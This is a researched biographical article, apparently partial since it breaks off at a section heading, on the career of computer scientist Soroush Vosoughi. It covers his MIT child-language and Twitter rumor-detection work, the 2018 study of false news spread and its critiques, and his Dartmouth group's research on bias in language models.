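# Soroush Vosoughi: career from the MIT Media Lab to Dartmouth computer science

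## Who is Soroush Vosoughi, and what did he study at MIT?

Soroush Vosoughi is an associate professor of computer science at Dartmouth College, where he leads the Minds, Machines, and Society group. His most widely reported work is a 2018 study in *Science* on how true and false news spread on Twitter. He has since turned to studying language models.

Soroush Vosoughi works in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with analyzing and producing human language. Before Dartmouth, he spent more than ten years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), nearly all of them at its Media Lab. MIT described the lab as an interdisciplinary laboratory for projects where technology, multimedia, sciences, art and design meet, according to *Twitter and MIT Link for Social Media Understanding* (Daily Research News Online, 2014).

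Vosoughi joined Deb Roy's research group at MIT in spring 2005, when he was a freshman, according to the acknowledgments of his doctoral thesis, *Automatic Detection and Verification of Rumors on Twitter* (Vosoughi, 2015). Kai-yuh Hsiao, then a doctoral student in the group, hired him to work on a robot called Trisk, and Vosoughi credits most of what followed to Hsiao's gamble on an inexperienced freshman. He took a bachelor's degree in 2008, a master's in 2010 and a doctorate in 2015. Both graduate degrees are in Media Arts and Sciences, and Roy supervised both theses. Over those years, Vosoughi moved from working on robots to studying how a child learns words, and then to studying rumors on Twitter.

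### One child's first words

In his master's thesis, *Interactions of caregiver speech and early word learning in the Speechome Corpus* (2010), Vosoughi tried to explain why one boy learned each of his early words when he did. The data came from the Human Speechome Project, which began in 2005. Its researchers fitted a family's home with 14 microphones and 11 cameras when the first child was born, and recorded for the first two to three years. They collected more than 120,000 hours of audio and 90,000 hours of video, which they estimated covered 70 percent of the child's waking life in that period.

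Far less of the recorded material was usable. Vosoughi studied the period when the boy was 9 to 24 months old, for which human transcribers had finished 218 days. He dropped overlapping speech, speech that the software could not confidently assign to a speaker, and speech too unclear to transcribe. This left a little over a million words. By his second birthday, the boy had said 517 different words in the transcripts. Vosoughi counted a word as learned on the first day the boy said it in the transcripts, and he analyzed the 461 words for which he had at least six caregiver utterances.

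He then measured six features of how the mother, father and nanny used each word before the boy first said it:

| Feature | What it measures | Correlation with age of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Repetition of the word within 51 seconds | −.37 |
| Intensity | Change in loudness on the word | −.35 |
| Duration | How drawn-out the word's sounds are | −.29 |
| Utterance length (inverted) | Shortness of the sentences around the word | −.25 |
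| Frequency | How often caregivers said the word | −.23 |
| Fundamental frequency | Change in pitch on the word | −.19 |

The minus signs mean that words with more of the feature tended to be learned earlier. Frequency ranks low on average, which is a little surprising, but for nouns it had the strongest correlation of the six features (−.48). For verbs it hardly mattered, and recurrence had the strongest correlation (−.45). The best linear combination of the features reached r = −.55, which accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in age. These figures somewhat overstate the relationship, because Vosoughi chose several of the definitions by searching for the highest correlation. He chose the 51-second window, for example, after testing every length from 1 to 600 seconds. However, the day of the week, which he included as a check, showed almost no correlation (.04).

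He next added each word's part of speech, which strengthened the correlation to −.66. To test the model on new words, he left out one word, redid the analysis on the other 460, predicted the age at which the boy first said the missing word, and repeated this for all 461. The predictions were off by 55 days on average. Among the large errors, the boy said "dad" and the nanny's name much earlier than predicted. He said his own name at 20 months rather than the predicted 18, presumably because children have little reason to say their own names.

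The model so far treated the caregivers as a fixed input. Vosoughi knew this was wrong because earlier work by Roy's group had found that parents simplified their sentences around a word as the child came close to saying it. He lined up the caregivers' speech by the date on which the boy first said each word and found the same pattern in all six features. As the date approached, sentences became shorter and repetition and emphasis increased, and then the trends reversed. The curves also bent sharply about four to five months before the first use (a valley in the second derivative, which measures how fast the rate of change is changing). A second model, which used only the timing of these bends, reached r = −.91 and predicted the date of first use to within 10 days on average.

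Vosoughi was suspicious of such a good result. He called it "shocking" and hesitated to say that the model was predicting anything. He guessed that the bend marks the time when the caregivers noticed that the boy understood the word. If so, the caregivers were reacting to his progress, and the model was detecting it through their reactions. Vosoughi was not sure of this either, since four or five months seemed a long gap between understanding a word and saying it.

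The thesis also includes two side experiments related to his later field. In the first, Vosoughi built a detector to distinguish speech directed at the child from speech the child could merely overhear. It relied partly on small language models that estimated each word's probability from the word before it. When the analysis used only child-directed speech, the first correlation strengthened from −.55 to −.64. In the second, he tried to replace the human transcribers with automatic speech recognition, hoping to build machines that learn language as a child does. The attempt failed because both correlations shrank to around −.1, largely because the recognizer could not recognize the boy's speech.

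A study of one child cannot show that other children learn in the same way, or separate general patterns from the habits of these three adults. The correlations also do not show that emphasis or repetition caused the boy's learning, and the analysis left out everything he saw. Vosoughi listed most of these limits and hoped to record several more families with a portable version of the equipment.

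### The marathon bombing and a new topic

Vosoughi moved away from child language after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 15, 2013, in which two bombs killed three people and injured an estimated 264. He had just left the lab when the news broke, according to The Outline's *Here's proof of what we all suspected*. Digital Trends' *Fake news spreads faster than truth, but bots aren't to blame* places him in his dormitory during the manhunt, following events on social media. "Twitter became our main source of news," he told MIT News for its article *Study*, but he came to realize that much of what he was reading was rumor. Roy had the same experience, as the MIT Media Lab's *Frequently asked questions* on the later research recounts. Vosoughi asked Roy whether he could change his thesis topic, and they settled on a model that would predict whether a rumor on Twitter was true.

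The University of Washington paper *Hold that RT* (2016) found that misinformation about the Boston Marathon bombing spread widely on Twitter even though users tried to correct it. The largest false rumor in Vosoughi's account named a missing university student as a suspect. Vosoughi dedicated his thesis to Sean Collier, the MIT police officer killed in the days after the bombing.

Vosoughi spent most of his graduate years, including the time when he changed topic, in Roy's group Cognitive Machines, although accounts of this work usually link it to Roy's later Media Lab group, the Laboratory for Social Machines, which studied social media. MIT announced that laboratory in October 2014, about seven months before Vosoughi submitted his thesis, so the link is accurate only for the end of his doctorate. Twitter committed $10 million to the laboratory over five years and opened its full archive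 of public tweets, as MIT News reported in *MIT launches Laboratory for Social Machines with major Twitter investment*. Roy was also Twitter's chief media scientist at the time, though MIT said the laboratory would have complete academic independence.

### How the rumor system works

In his doctoral thesis, Vosoughi defined a rumor as unverified information that spreads on Twitter and may prove true or false. In practice, he treated a rumor as a collection of tweets that make the same claim in different words. These tweets spread through many cascades, which are unbroken chains of retweets that each start from one original tweet. He built a program called Hearsift to find rumors and another called Rumor Gauge to assess whether they were true.

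Hearsift first has to separate assertions from tweets that do other things, such as ask questions, give advice or vent. Three undergraduates labeled several thousand tweets by type, and Vosoughi trained a classifier on the 7,563 tweets whose labels all three agreed on. The classifier used 3,313 yes-or-no features, such as whether a tweet contained particular phrases, emoticons, swear words or fragments of grammatical structure. It identified assertions with 91 percent accuracy. Its accuracy on ordinary tweets is probably lower, because Vosoughi left out the nearly two fifths of tweets that the students disagreed on, which were harder to classify.

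The next job is to group assertions that make the same claim. Hearsift turns each tweet into a list of numbers, one per word, with a high number for words that are rare in the whole collection and a low one for words like "the". Two tweets count as similar if their lists point in nearly the same direction:

similarity(d₁, d₂) = (d₁ · d₂) / (‖d₁‖ ‖d₂‖)

The program starts with each tweet in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until it reaches a stopping point chosen by the user. The remaining clusters are the rumors. For the marathon bombing, the first step cut about 20 million tweets to about 10 million, and clustering then reduced the number of items by a factor of roughly ten thousand.

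For Rumor Gauge, Vosoughi considered 37 features and kept the 17 that had a statistically significant link to whether a rumor was true. Four concern language, such as the share of tweets that contain a negation. Six describe the users, including how many followers they have, whether Twitter has verified them, and how mixed the replies to them are. The other seven describe how the rumor spread. For these, he used the record of who followed whom to work out who had probably retweeted whom, because Twitter's data credited every retweet to the original author.

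The most informative feature, which alone gave 68 percent accuracy, was the fraction of retweets in which a user retweeted someone with fewer followers. This fraction was higher for true rumors. Vosoughi's explanation is that people with large audiences have a reputation to lose, so they pass on a stranger's claim only when they have good reason to believe it.

He used hidden Markov models because the way the features change over time matters. A hidden Markov model describes a process that moves between states nobody can observe. The chance of each move depends only on the current state, and each state tends to produce certain visible readings. Here the readings are the 17 features, measured at regular intervals, such as every hour, and a hidden state might be "trustworthy accounts have just started to join in". Standard algorithms can estimate all the model's probabilities from example sequences,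 then calculate how likely any new sequence would be under the model.

Vosoughi trained one such model on true rumors and one on false rumors. For a new rumor with readings X, the rule is simple:

predict "true" if P(X | true-rumor model) > P(X | false-rumor model), and "false" if the reverse holds

The difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities gives the confidence. The program repeats the comparison as more tweets come in, so its verdict can change while the rumor is still spreading.

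### What 75 percent means

The test set had 209 rumors, 113 false and 96 true. The marathon bombing, the 2014 Ebola epidemic and the 2014 unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, supplied 59 of them, and the other 150 came from the fact-checking sites Snopes and FactCheck.org. Vosoughi reports a total of 938,806 tweets, but his average of 3,056 per rumor gives only about 639,000, perhaps because the average counts only tweets sent before trusted sources settled whether a rumor was true. For each rumor, he trained the system on the other 208, then had it classify the rumor as true or false using only tweets from before that point. The system was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for a classifier built on features from earlier research and 54 percent for labeling every rumor false.

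*Rumor Gauge* (Vosoughi, Mohsenvand and Roy, 2017), the journal version, uses the same 209 rumors and reports the same 75 percent, but compares it with stronger rival methods, the best of which reached 69 percent. The researchers also gave the same 17 features to an ordinary classifier that ignores time. It scored 68 percent, which is decent evidence that the hidden Markov models improved the result.

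The main result is based on only 209 rumors, and the margin over the best rival is about a dozen of them. A simple 95 percent confidence interval for the result runs from about 69 to 81 percent, with the rival's score right at the lower edge. Vosoughi and colleagues point out that each rumor contains at least 1,000 tweets, but tweets within one rumor are not independent evidence about rumors in general. The models are also large for the data. With 20 hidden states and 17 features that may vary together, each has roughly 3,800 parameters to estimate from about a hundred rumors. Testing on held-out rumors protects against the worst overfitting, but less well if the researchers used all 209 rumors to choose the 17 features.

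People picked the test rumors by hand, so the 75 percent measures Rumor Gauge alone, not the two programs working together. The test included only rumors that had at least 1,000 tweets and a clear answer from three trusted sources.

According to the journal abstract, the algorithm beat every other public source, including journalists and police. It was faster in the sense that its verdict used only tweets posted before a rumor was confirmed. In one case, a true report that a Nigerian nurse with suspected Ebola had fled quarantine, it leaned toward the correct verdict several hours before confirmation. But across the whole set, it was barely more accurate than chance until halfway between a rumor's first tweet and its confirmation, and it reached 75 percent only just before confirmation. The average rumor took 51 hours to resolve, so the system was of little use for roughly the first day,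 when people in an emergency would most want it.

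## What did he do as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT and Harvard?

After finishing his doctorate in 2015, Vosoughi stayed at the Laboratory for Social Machines as a postdoctoral associate. He was also a fellow, and later an affiliate, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. He held positions at both places in April 2018, when he was the guest on Parsing Science's *How Misinformation Spreads Online* (2018), a podcast episode about his research. Between 2016 and 2019 he also advised the nonprofit Cortico on technical matters, a role the Berkman Klein Center still listed when he was about to join Dartmouth.

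His two best-documented projects from these years relied on the laboratory's unusual access to Twitter's data. The first tracked the 2016 US presidential campaign, and the second was the *Science* study of true and false news.

### The Electome

The Electome was a system that measured what Twitter users and journalists discussed during the campaign. Its leaders thought election coverage dwelt too much on who was ahead, and wanted to draw attention to what they called the "horse race of ideas". The Knight Foundation gave the project $648,000, according to CivSource's *Electome Aims to Track Voter Perceptions on Issues* (2015). Twitter also supported it, according to MIT Media Lab's *The Electome* (2017).

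The system took in every tweet, about 500 million a day, and 5,000 to 6,000 daily stories from 30 news sites. Machine-learning programs picked out the tweets and stories about the election, then sorted them by topic, candidate and organization. According to West and Gillani's *The Electome*, the team measured each issue's share of the conversation on Twitter and in the press, and counted tweets that mentioned both an issue and a candidate to work out which issues people associated with each candidate. The team also measured how much of the conversation concerned policy rather than polls or personalities, how much of it contained insults, slurs or threats of violence, and who was influencing the conversation.

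The press and Twitter often focused on different topics. Roy told MIT News that during two weeks of the vice-presidential selection, about a third of all stories from the leading news sources were about the choice, but only about 3 percent of tweets were. Russell Stevens, who led the project's deployment, said that people tweeted less about jobs, taxes and inequality than about national security, immigration, guns and race. He also said that the people tweeting about the election were mostly men, so the tweets can't be taken as the opinions of voters in general. The laboratory worked with the Roper Center, a polling archive at Cornell University, to add survey results to its dashboards.

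Vosoughi was the Electome's technical director and led the graduate students who developed its algorithms, according to his MIT Media Lab profile, *Soroush Vosoughi*. Other key researchers included Roy and William Powers, a former Washington journalist. Vosoughi also wrote some of the published analyses. MIT Media Lab's *Electome Analyses* lists a July 2016 article with Powers on the vice-presidential contenders and an August one with Andrew Heyward and Uzra Khan on whether Trump's or Clinton's followers tweeted more about the election.

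### What the debate commission received

The Commission on Presidential Debates, which organized the televised debates, made the Electome an official partner. Accounts differ on what the commission received. The Commission on Presidential Debates (2016) announced on September 14 that the project would provide a web dashboard in the rooms where reporters filed their stories, so they could see how the Twitter conversation changed before, during and after each debate. The same announcement names Facebook and Google as the companies giving data to the moderators, and does not mention the Electome as doing so. CIO's *MIT aims to makes sense of Twitter's presidential debate firehose* also describes the commission as asking for help informing the media.

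The Media Lab's accounts go further. West and Gillani write that the lab offered its analysis to both moderators and journalists. The lab wrote in January 2017 that the project gave the moderators data and suggested questions. According to Vosoughi's profile, the analytics were used to brief the moderators of all the presidential debates.

These accounts are compatible, since the commission published its plans before the first debate and could have added briefings later. The dashboard is better documented because both sides describe it, while only the Media Lab provides evidence for the briefings. Offering moderators an analysis is also not the same as briefing them with it. None of these accounts identifies a debate question that came from the Electome.

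### The study of true and false news

For the *Science* study, Vosoughi and Roy worked with Sinan Aral, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management who had studied social networks and had advised Vosoughi in graduate school. In his thesis, Vosoughi had tried to predict whether a rumor was true. The three now studied how true and false rumors spread differently.

In *The spread of true and false news online*, published in March 2018, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral used verdicts from six fact-checking sites, including Snopes, PolitiFact and FactCheck.org. Whenever someone on Twitter replied to a tweet with a link to one of these sites, the researchers collected the original tweet and all its retweets, and matched the tweet to the site's verdict of true, false or mixed. The sites agreed with one another 95 to 98 percent of the time.

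This gave them about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, in which about 3 million people tweeted or retweeted more than 4.5 million times. The abstract calls these cascades "stories", but one story can have many cascades. The researchers counted any claim made on Twitter as "news", whether or not a news organization had reported it. They avoided the term "fake news" because politicians had begun using it for any coverage they disliked.

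They compared the true and false cascades on several measures:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Number of retweet steps from the original tweet | True cascades never went beyond 10; false ones reached 19 |
| Size | Number of users in the cascade | True cascades rarely passed 1,000; the top 1 percent of false ones had 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Maximum breadth | Largest number of users at any one depth | Greater for false cascades |
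| Structural virality | How far the cascade spread from person to person, as opposed to from one big source | Greater for false cascades |
| Speed | Time to reach a given size or depth | True cascades took about 6 times as long to reach 1,500 people and 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10 |

Structural virality, the least familiar of these, is based on the average number of retweet steps between any two users in the cascade. The average is about 2 if 100 people all retweet a celebrity directly and 34 if they retweet one another in a single line, and real cascades fall somewhere in between.

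The pattern held in every category of news, and false political news spread furthest. In *The Grim Conclusions of the Largest-Ever Study of Fake News*, Meyer (2018) cites the researchers' estimates that about 1,300 people shared a largely true story that Donald Trump had lent his plane to a sick child, while roughly 38,000 shared a false one that a cousin had denounced him in an obituary.

The sixfold figure became the most quoted result, but it is easy to misread. The 1,500 people are those who tweeted or retweeted the claim, not everyone who saw it, as The Outline implied by calling them "viewers." Very few true cascades got that big, so the figure compares the most successful true and false cascades and doesn't describe a typical tweet.

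### Looking for an explanation

The researchers found that users who spread falsehoods had fewer followers, followed fewer people, tweeted less, had joined Twitter more recently and were less often verified, so bigger audiences did not explain the spread of falsehoods. When they modeled the chance of a retweet and held these characteristics of the original poster constant, falsehoods were still 70 percent more likely to be retweeted.

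Vosoughi and colleagues also tested whether automated accounts, or bots, explained why true and false news spread differently. For their main analysis, they removed bots using a detection program. They then put the bots back, tried a second detection program, and removed every cascade that a bot had started. The main results held each time. Bots sped up true and false news about equally, so the researchers attributed the difference to humans. Dave Karpf, a political scientist at George Washington University, pointed out to Meyer that an average over ten years could hide a recent surge in bots built to spread propaganda. Vosoughi agreed that the study could not settle this, because his team had not examined how the role of bots changed over time.

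The explanation the researchers favored was novelty. They took about 5,000 users who had spread rumors and sampled some 25,000 tweets that these users had been exposed to in the 60 days before they retweeted one. A topic model, a program that infers subjects from words that tend to occur together, described every tweet as a mixture of 200 topics. The researchers could then calculate how far a rumor's mixture was from that of the earlier tweets. One of their three measures was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two mixtures P and Q is

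D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of topic i in each. It is zero when the mixtures are identical and grows as they diverge. False rumors were more novel than true ones on all three measures.

This shows that false rumors covered less familiar topics, but not that users found them surprising, so the researchers also counted emotional words in the replies. False rumors drew more surprise and disgust, while true ones drew more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. The gap was largest for surprise, at 0.205 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. For the four emotions linked to true rumors it was at most 0.061, which is tiny, although with this much data even tiny differences are statistically significant. Vosoughi and colleagues did not claim that novelty causes retweets, and called for interviews and experiments to find out what does.

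### The news that nobody checks

Most true news is never fact-checked, because nobody doubts it. Alexios Mantzarlis, writing for Poynter (2018), objected that the press had presented a comparison of fact-checked claims as a comparison of truth and falsehood in general. Meyer's example is Barack Obama's tweet celebrating his re-election, for years the most retweeted post on Twitter. No fact-checker had any reason to confirm that he had won, so the tweet was not in the sample. The researchers narrowed the sample further by including a cascade only if somebody had replied with a link to a fact-check.

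The researchers had anticipated part of this problem. They ran an automated rumor detector on 3 million English-language tweets from 2016, and three undergraduates investigated the rumors it found, discarding any that the fact-checking sites had covered. The students worked separately and agreed on 90 percent of 13,240 cascades. Among these, false rumors again spread further, faster, deeper and more broadly.

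This is a good answer to the worry that fact-checkers pick unusual rumors, but a weaker one to Mantzarlis, because the students were still looking at rumors and not at ordinary news as a whole. Aral confirmed on Twitter that the fact-checked stories did not represent all true and false news. *Sorry I Lied About Fake News* (Engber, 2022) recounts Roy's warning that people had "over-interpreted" the findings, which applied most clearly to claims that the six organizations had checked. The next day, *The Guardian* reported that lies spread six times faster than the truth on Twitter.

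### Cascades of equal size

The most informative challenge came three years later from Jonas Juul of Cornell University and Johan Ugander of Stanford University. They reproduced the 2018 result with the same data, then asked whether "farther, faster, deeper and more broadly" were four separate findings, because a cascade that reaches more people will usually also be deeper and broader. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), they paired true and false cascades that had reached the same number of people, and the differences in shape disappeared. Differences between the spread of videos, images, news and petitions persisted after the same matching, which shows that the method can detect such differences where they exist.

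They concluded that false news is mainly more infectious, meaning that a person who sees it is more likely to pass it on. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if each share of a true story led on average to 0.5 further shares, and each share of a false story to 0.85, which is 70 percent more, the average cascade would have 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 people for the true story and 1/(1 − 0.85) ≈ 6.7 for the false one. The higher infectiousness alone would also tend to make the false story's cascades deeper.

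False news in the data did reach more people, and the reanalysis attributes the other differences to that wider reach. Many people nevertheless took the reanalysis for a refutation. In March 2022 a feature in *Science* reported that the difference between true and false news had vanished on reanalysis, and the journalist Daniel Engber spread the claim on Twitter before *Science* corrected it. Juul told Engber that he has to clear up this misunderstanding almost every time he presents the work.

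The result changes how one should respond to false news. Ugander told Stanford News (*The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread*, 2021) that restraining accounts with huge followings, or flagging long retweet chains, would slow true and false news equally. He preferred measures that make people less likely to share falsehoods, such as prompting them to think about accuracy first. The result also suggests that programs will struggle to recognize a falsehood from the shape of its cascade. Vosoughi's doctoral system is less affected than it might seem, because its best single feature concerned who retweeted whom.

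Infectiousness may not be the full explanation either. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) examines individual retweets instead of whole cascades. In that analysis, false rumors' advantage in attracting retweets grew further down the chain and shrank as a rumor aged. The findings on age and crowd behavior held after the researchers controlled for cascade size.

How much harm all this sharing does is still under active debate, according to *Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness* (2025). In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) followed two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the COVID-19 pandemic, and found no significant link between using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram and becoming worse at telling true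 claims from false ones. This fits an earlier review, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), in which Budak, Nyhan and colleagues concluded that most people see little false content and that counts of sharing are a poor guide to what people see or believe.

### His own view of the problem

Vosoughi did not think Twitter was the root cause. "People like to pass gossip and rumors around," he told The Outline in 2018, adding that social media had amplified something that had always been part of human nature. He was more cautious with Meyer, saying the pattern "might have something to do with human nature".

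The caution was sensible, because the study covered only Twitter and so could not separate what people are like from what Twitter encouraged them to do. Twitter also paid for the research and supplied the data, and Roy was its chief media scientist until 2017. A conclusion that blamed users more than the platform was convenient for the company, but Juul and Ugander reproduced the basic result, which gives some reassurance about the numbers.

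Vosoughi doubted that censoring false information was the answer. He suggested that platforms show whether an account had a record of sharing reliable reports and let users decide what to pass on, which he compared to printing calorie counts on food. He also told MIT News that some people may spread falsehoods deliberately and others unwittingly, in which case the two groups would require different tactics. The labels would presumably help only with people who spread falsehoods unwittingly.

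The *Science* paper also recommended labels and incentives alongside efforts against bots, but the researchers had not tested either labels or incentives. Later evidence on a related idea is encouraging. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* reports sizable drops in engagement after posts on X (formerly Twitter) received a note that users had rated helpful. Those notes add context to a single post, whereas Vosoughi wanted to show the track record of the account behind it.

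## How did his career and research group develop at Dartmouth?

Vosoughi joined Dartmouth as an assistant professor of computer science in the academic year 2018–19. Dartmouth (2019) announced him that February as one of 32 new professors, four of them in computer science. No account gives the month he started, but he still held his posts at MIT and Harvard in April 2018, so he must have arrived between then and the announcement.

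For the announcement, Vosoughi described his work as mining and modeling social networks, and said he had most recently been studying how misinformation spreads on them. He had brought this research from MIT. He listed natural language processing among his fields but did not mention language models.

### How the group took shape

The founding date of his research group, Minds, Machines, and Society, is also uncertain. The group's news list starts in February 2020, but the group may have formed earlier. It had ten papers accepted between March and December 2020.

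Two of Vosoughi's Dartmouth profiles show how his group's interests changed. The older one describes the group as mainly interested in computational social science, specifically building tools, many of them from NLP, to study political polarization, propaganda, rumors, mental health and hate speech. The later one includes many of the same topics but starts with large language models and their "anti-social tendencies", such as promoting stereotypes. It also adds models that handle images, and applications to health and genetics.

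In *Exploring Language Use Through the Lens of AI*, an interview for Dartmouth's admissions office, Vosoughi agreed that he had been researching large language models years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His group's paper on political bias in language models supports his account, since a leading conference accepted it in December 2020, almost two years before that release.

Undergraduates have done a fair amount of the group's work. The group guided eight senior theses in the 2022–23 academic year, and three of its undergraduates won Dartmouth computing prizes in June 2023. One of them, Brian Wang, co-authored two of the group's main conference papers from 2023, one on stereotypes in language models and one on testing the models' grammatical knowledge.

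### Three doctorates in eight weeks

Three of the group's doctoral students defended their theses in early 2024. Yiren Jian defended on January 4, with a thesis on training models that combine language with images, *Efficient and Effective Learning of Foundational Large Multi-Modal Models*. Weicheng Ma defended on January 15 and Ruibo Liu on February 28.

The group's website lists the same thesis title, "Interpretations Allow for an Easy Cure", for Ma and Liu. This is evidently a copying error, because Dartmouth's library holds a separate thesis by each, neither under that title. Ma's *Mitigating Safety Issues in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) used methods for interpreting a model's inner workings to find and reduce problems such as stereotyping, which fits the title on the website. Liu's *Aligning Language Models with the Human World* (2024) proposed ways for models to learn from simulated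 social interactions and from experience grounded in the world.

Liu and Jian both went to companies where they had been interns. Liu worked at Google Brain in 2022 and 2023 and became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that absorbed it, where Liu helped develop the language models Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and Gemma. Jian spent the summer of 2023 at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and worked for both companies as a research scientist from February 2024 to March 2025. Jian is now a researcher at OpenAI. Ma kept publishing with Vosoughi after the doctorate, including a 2025 paper on using several language models to generate examples of persuasive dialogue.

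A fourth student, Sean Xie, finished in 2025. In *Exploring the Facets of Responsible AI*, Xie (2025) studied how to explain language models' answers, how biased the models are about race and LGBTQ+ people in health care, and how they reason about moral questions. Vosoughi was the first of Xie's three advisers, alongside Saeed Hassanpour and Adam Breuer.

The group's current members are harder to identify, because its website has carried a notice since November 2024 that the news is out of date. The best substitute is the publication list from Dartmouth, where a few junior researchers appear repeatedly in 2025. Chunhui Zhang is on seven of that year's papers and Zhongyu Ouyang on six, mostly about memory and reasoning in language models or about video. Ivory Yang is first author of four papers on endangered languages, three about identifying Native American languages and one about Nüshu,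 a script that women in part of China once used. The list does not give anyone's position, so some of these people may have left or may never have been Vosoughi's own students. Chiyu Ma's membership is more certain, since the group called Ma one of its students in October 2023 and Ma and Vosoughi were still publishing together in 2026.

### Collaborators

His closest senior collaborator at Dartmouth appears to be Hassanpour, who leads the university's Center for Precision Health and Artificial Intelligence. They wrote at least seven papers together between 2023 and 2025. Several concern language models that can explain their own decisions, and one measures racial and LGBTQ+ bias in models used for health care. Another presents a collection of manipulative dialogues, and another introduces a measure of how much a sentence implies without stating it. Vosoughi was also a co-investigator on Hassanpour's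 2022 proposal to the National Institutes of Health for research on digital pathology, the computer analysis of tissue images.

The connection with Google seems to have come largely through Liu. He and Vosoughi worked with Jason Wei, Denny Zhou, Andrew Dai and others on *Mind's Eye*, a 2023 paper about using a physics simulator to help a language model answer questions about the physical world. Google Research lists the paper among Liu's publications. Zhou and Dai then joined them for a 2024 paper on social alignment, or training a language model to give answers that fit the values and norms of the people it serves. Zhou also sat on Liu's thesis committee. Wei had already co-authored the political bias paper with the group.

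A second 2023 paper with Google tested whether language models can reason step by step in many languages. Zhou and Wei are among its authors, but Vosoughi and his student Suraj Srivats are only two of the twelve, so it looks less like the group's own project.

Two people outside Dartmouth have each written several papers with Vosoughi. Diyi Yang of Stanford worked with him on social alignment, stereotypes in language models, and using the models to simulate how people respond to misinformation. Chenyan Jia worked with Liu and Vosoughi on political bias, teaching models to revise harmful answers, and social alignment.

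Vosoughi also pursued his older interest in society and public data through other collaborations. In May 2020, he and Neeti Pokhriyal won a seed grant from Dartmouth's Irving Institute, which studies energy and society. With Emmanuel Letouzé, they later published a method for using satellite data to estimate access to energy in the years between censuses. Participation bias, the difference between the people who post about an issue and the population as a whole, had been a weakness of the Electome. In 2023, Pokhriyal, Benjamin Valentino and Vosoughi published a way to measure this bias on social media.

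Students sometimes brought collaborators with them. Although Vosoughi works in NLP, he co-authored a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications* on predicting the structure of RNA-protein complexes. His co-authors included Jian and Chen Zeng, who had supervised Jian's master's degree in physics at George Washington University.

### Awards and grants

These are his main awards and grants at Dartmouth, apart from the seed grant:

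| Date | Award or grant | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Amazon Research Award (2019 round) | "Protecting Online Anonymity Through Linguistic Style Transfer" |
| February 2021 | AAAI-21 Outstanding Paper Award, Special Track on AI for Social Impact | The paper on political bias in language models |
| June 2022 | Google Research Scholar Award in NLP | "Culture-Aware Language Models" |
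| September 2022 | Faculty Research Grant, Dartmouth's Ethics Institute | Measuring participation bias on social media |
| September 2022 | Junior Faculty Fellowship, Dartmouth | General support, with no project named |
| August 2023 | John Templeton Foundation grant | Studying and encouraging intellectual humility in online debate |

The Amazon project starts from the fact that people's writing habits can identify them even when they post anonymously. Linguistic style transfer, which rewrites a text in a different style while keeping its meaning, could hide those habits. Amazon gave awards to 51 researchers in that round, averaging $72,000 in cash and $15,000 in credits for its cloud computing service. It intended each award to pay for one or two graduate students or postdocs for a year, but did not publish the individual amounts.

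*Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models through Reinforced Calibration* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021), with Vosoughi as the last of six authors, won a 2021 prize from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI officially lists the prize as "Outstanding Paper Award: Special Track on AI for Social Impact", and Vosoughi's profile shortens this to "Outstanding Paper Award". His group and Liu call it "best paper", a name already in use the day after the opening ceremony, when AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAAI2021 best paper winners* (2021) reported three "best papers".

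AAAI gave the prize for a special track, where the honorable mention went to a paper on planning patrols to protect wildlife. Liu's website describes the prize as "3 out of 9034 submissions", which is correct as a count of the top prizes but makes it sound as if the paper competed against the whole conference. The prize is still a considerable honor for a group that was about two years old, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published an extended version of the paper in January 2022.

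With the Templeton grant, Vosoughi returned to studying public debate online, this time using language models. In 2024, he, Xiaobo Guo and three others published a paper on detecting intellectual humility, a willingness to accept that one's beliefs may be wrong, in online discussions. One of the three, Nabeel Gillani, had co-written an account of the Electome.

Vosoughi also led a Dartmouth team, Big Green, in the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, a contest to build AI systems that could forecast COVID-19 cases and recommend ways to limit them. In December 2020 his group reported that Big Green was competing against 104 teams from 28 countries. Big Green reached the final in January 2021 but presumably did not win a prize, since the group's news list has no later entry about the contest.

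### Tenure and present post

In July 2025 Dartmouth announced that it had promoted Vosoughi to associate professor with tenure, about seven years after he arrived. This was a normal pace for his cohort, as seven of the eleven people in arts and sciences who received the same promotion in that round had been among the new professors of 2018–19.

He continues to lead the Minds, Machines, and Society group. Since summer 2023 he has also been a technical associate director of Hassanpour's health center, a role that fits the group's move into medical uses of language models. He is a faculty member of the Institute for Security, Technology, and Society and an affiliate of the Irving Institute and the Quantitative Social Science and Quantitative Biomedical Sciences programs. Dartmouth also lists him among the faculty of its Cognitive Science program, a field related to his early research on how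 a child learns words.

After his promotion, Dartmouth listed his courses as covering machine learning, artificial intelligence, data mining, network science and the foundations of applied computer science. He also ran the computer science department's undergraduate program in fall 2020 and summer 2022. Outside the university, he was a technical adviser to the nonprofit startup Public Mind from 2021 to 2023, a role similar to his earlier one at Cortico.

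## What has his group done on language models, and what has he said about them?

Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate text. Vosoughi often calls their faults "antisocial tendencies". In a September 2025 interview with Dartmouth's admissions magazine, he defined these as a model's tendency "to be stereotypical, biased, or use hate speech". The Minds, Machines, and Society Group also counts misalignment with human values as an antisocial tendency. The phrase describes what a model writes and doesn't imply that the model has motives.

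The group's remedy is social alignment, which means encouraging behavior society approves of and discouraging behavior it doesn't. The definition doesn't specify whose values count.

### Political bias in GPT-2

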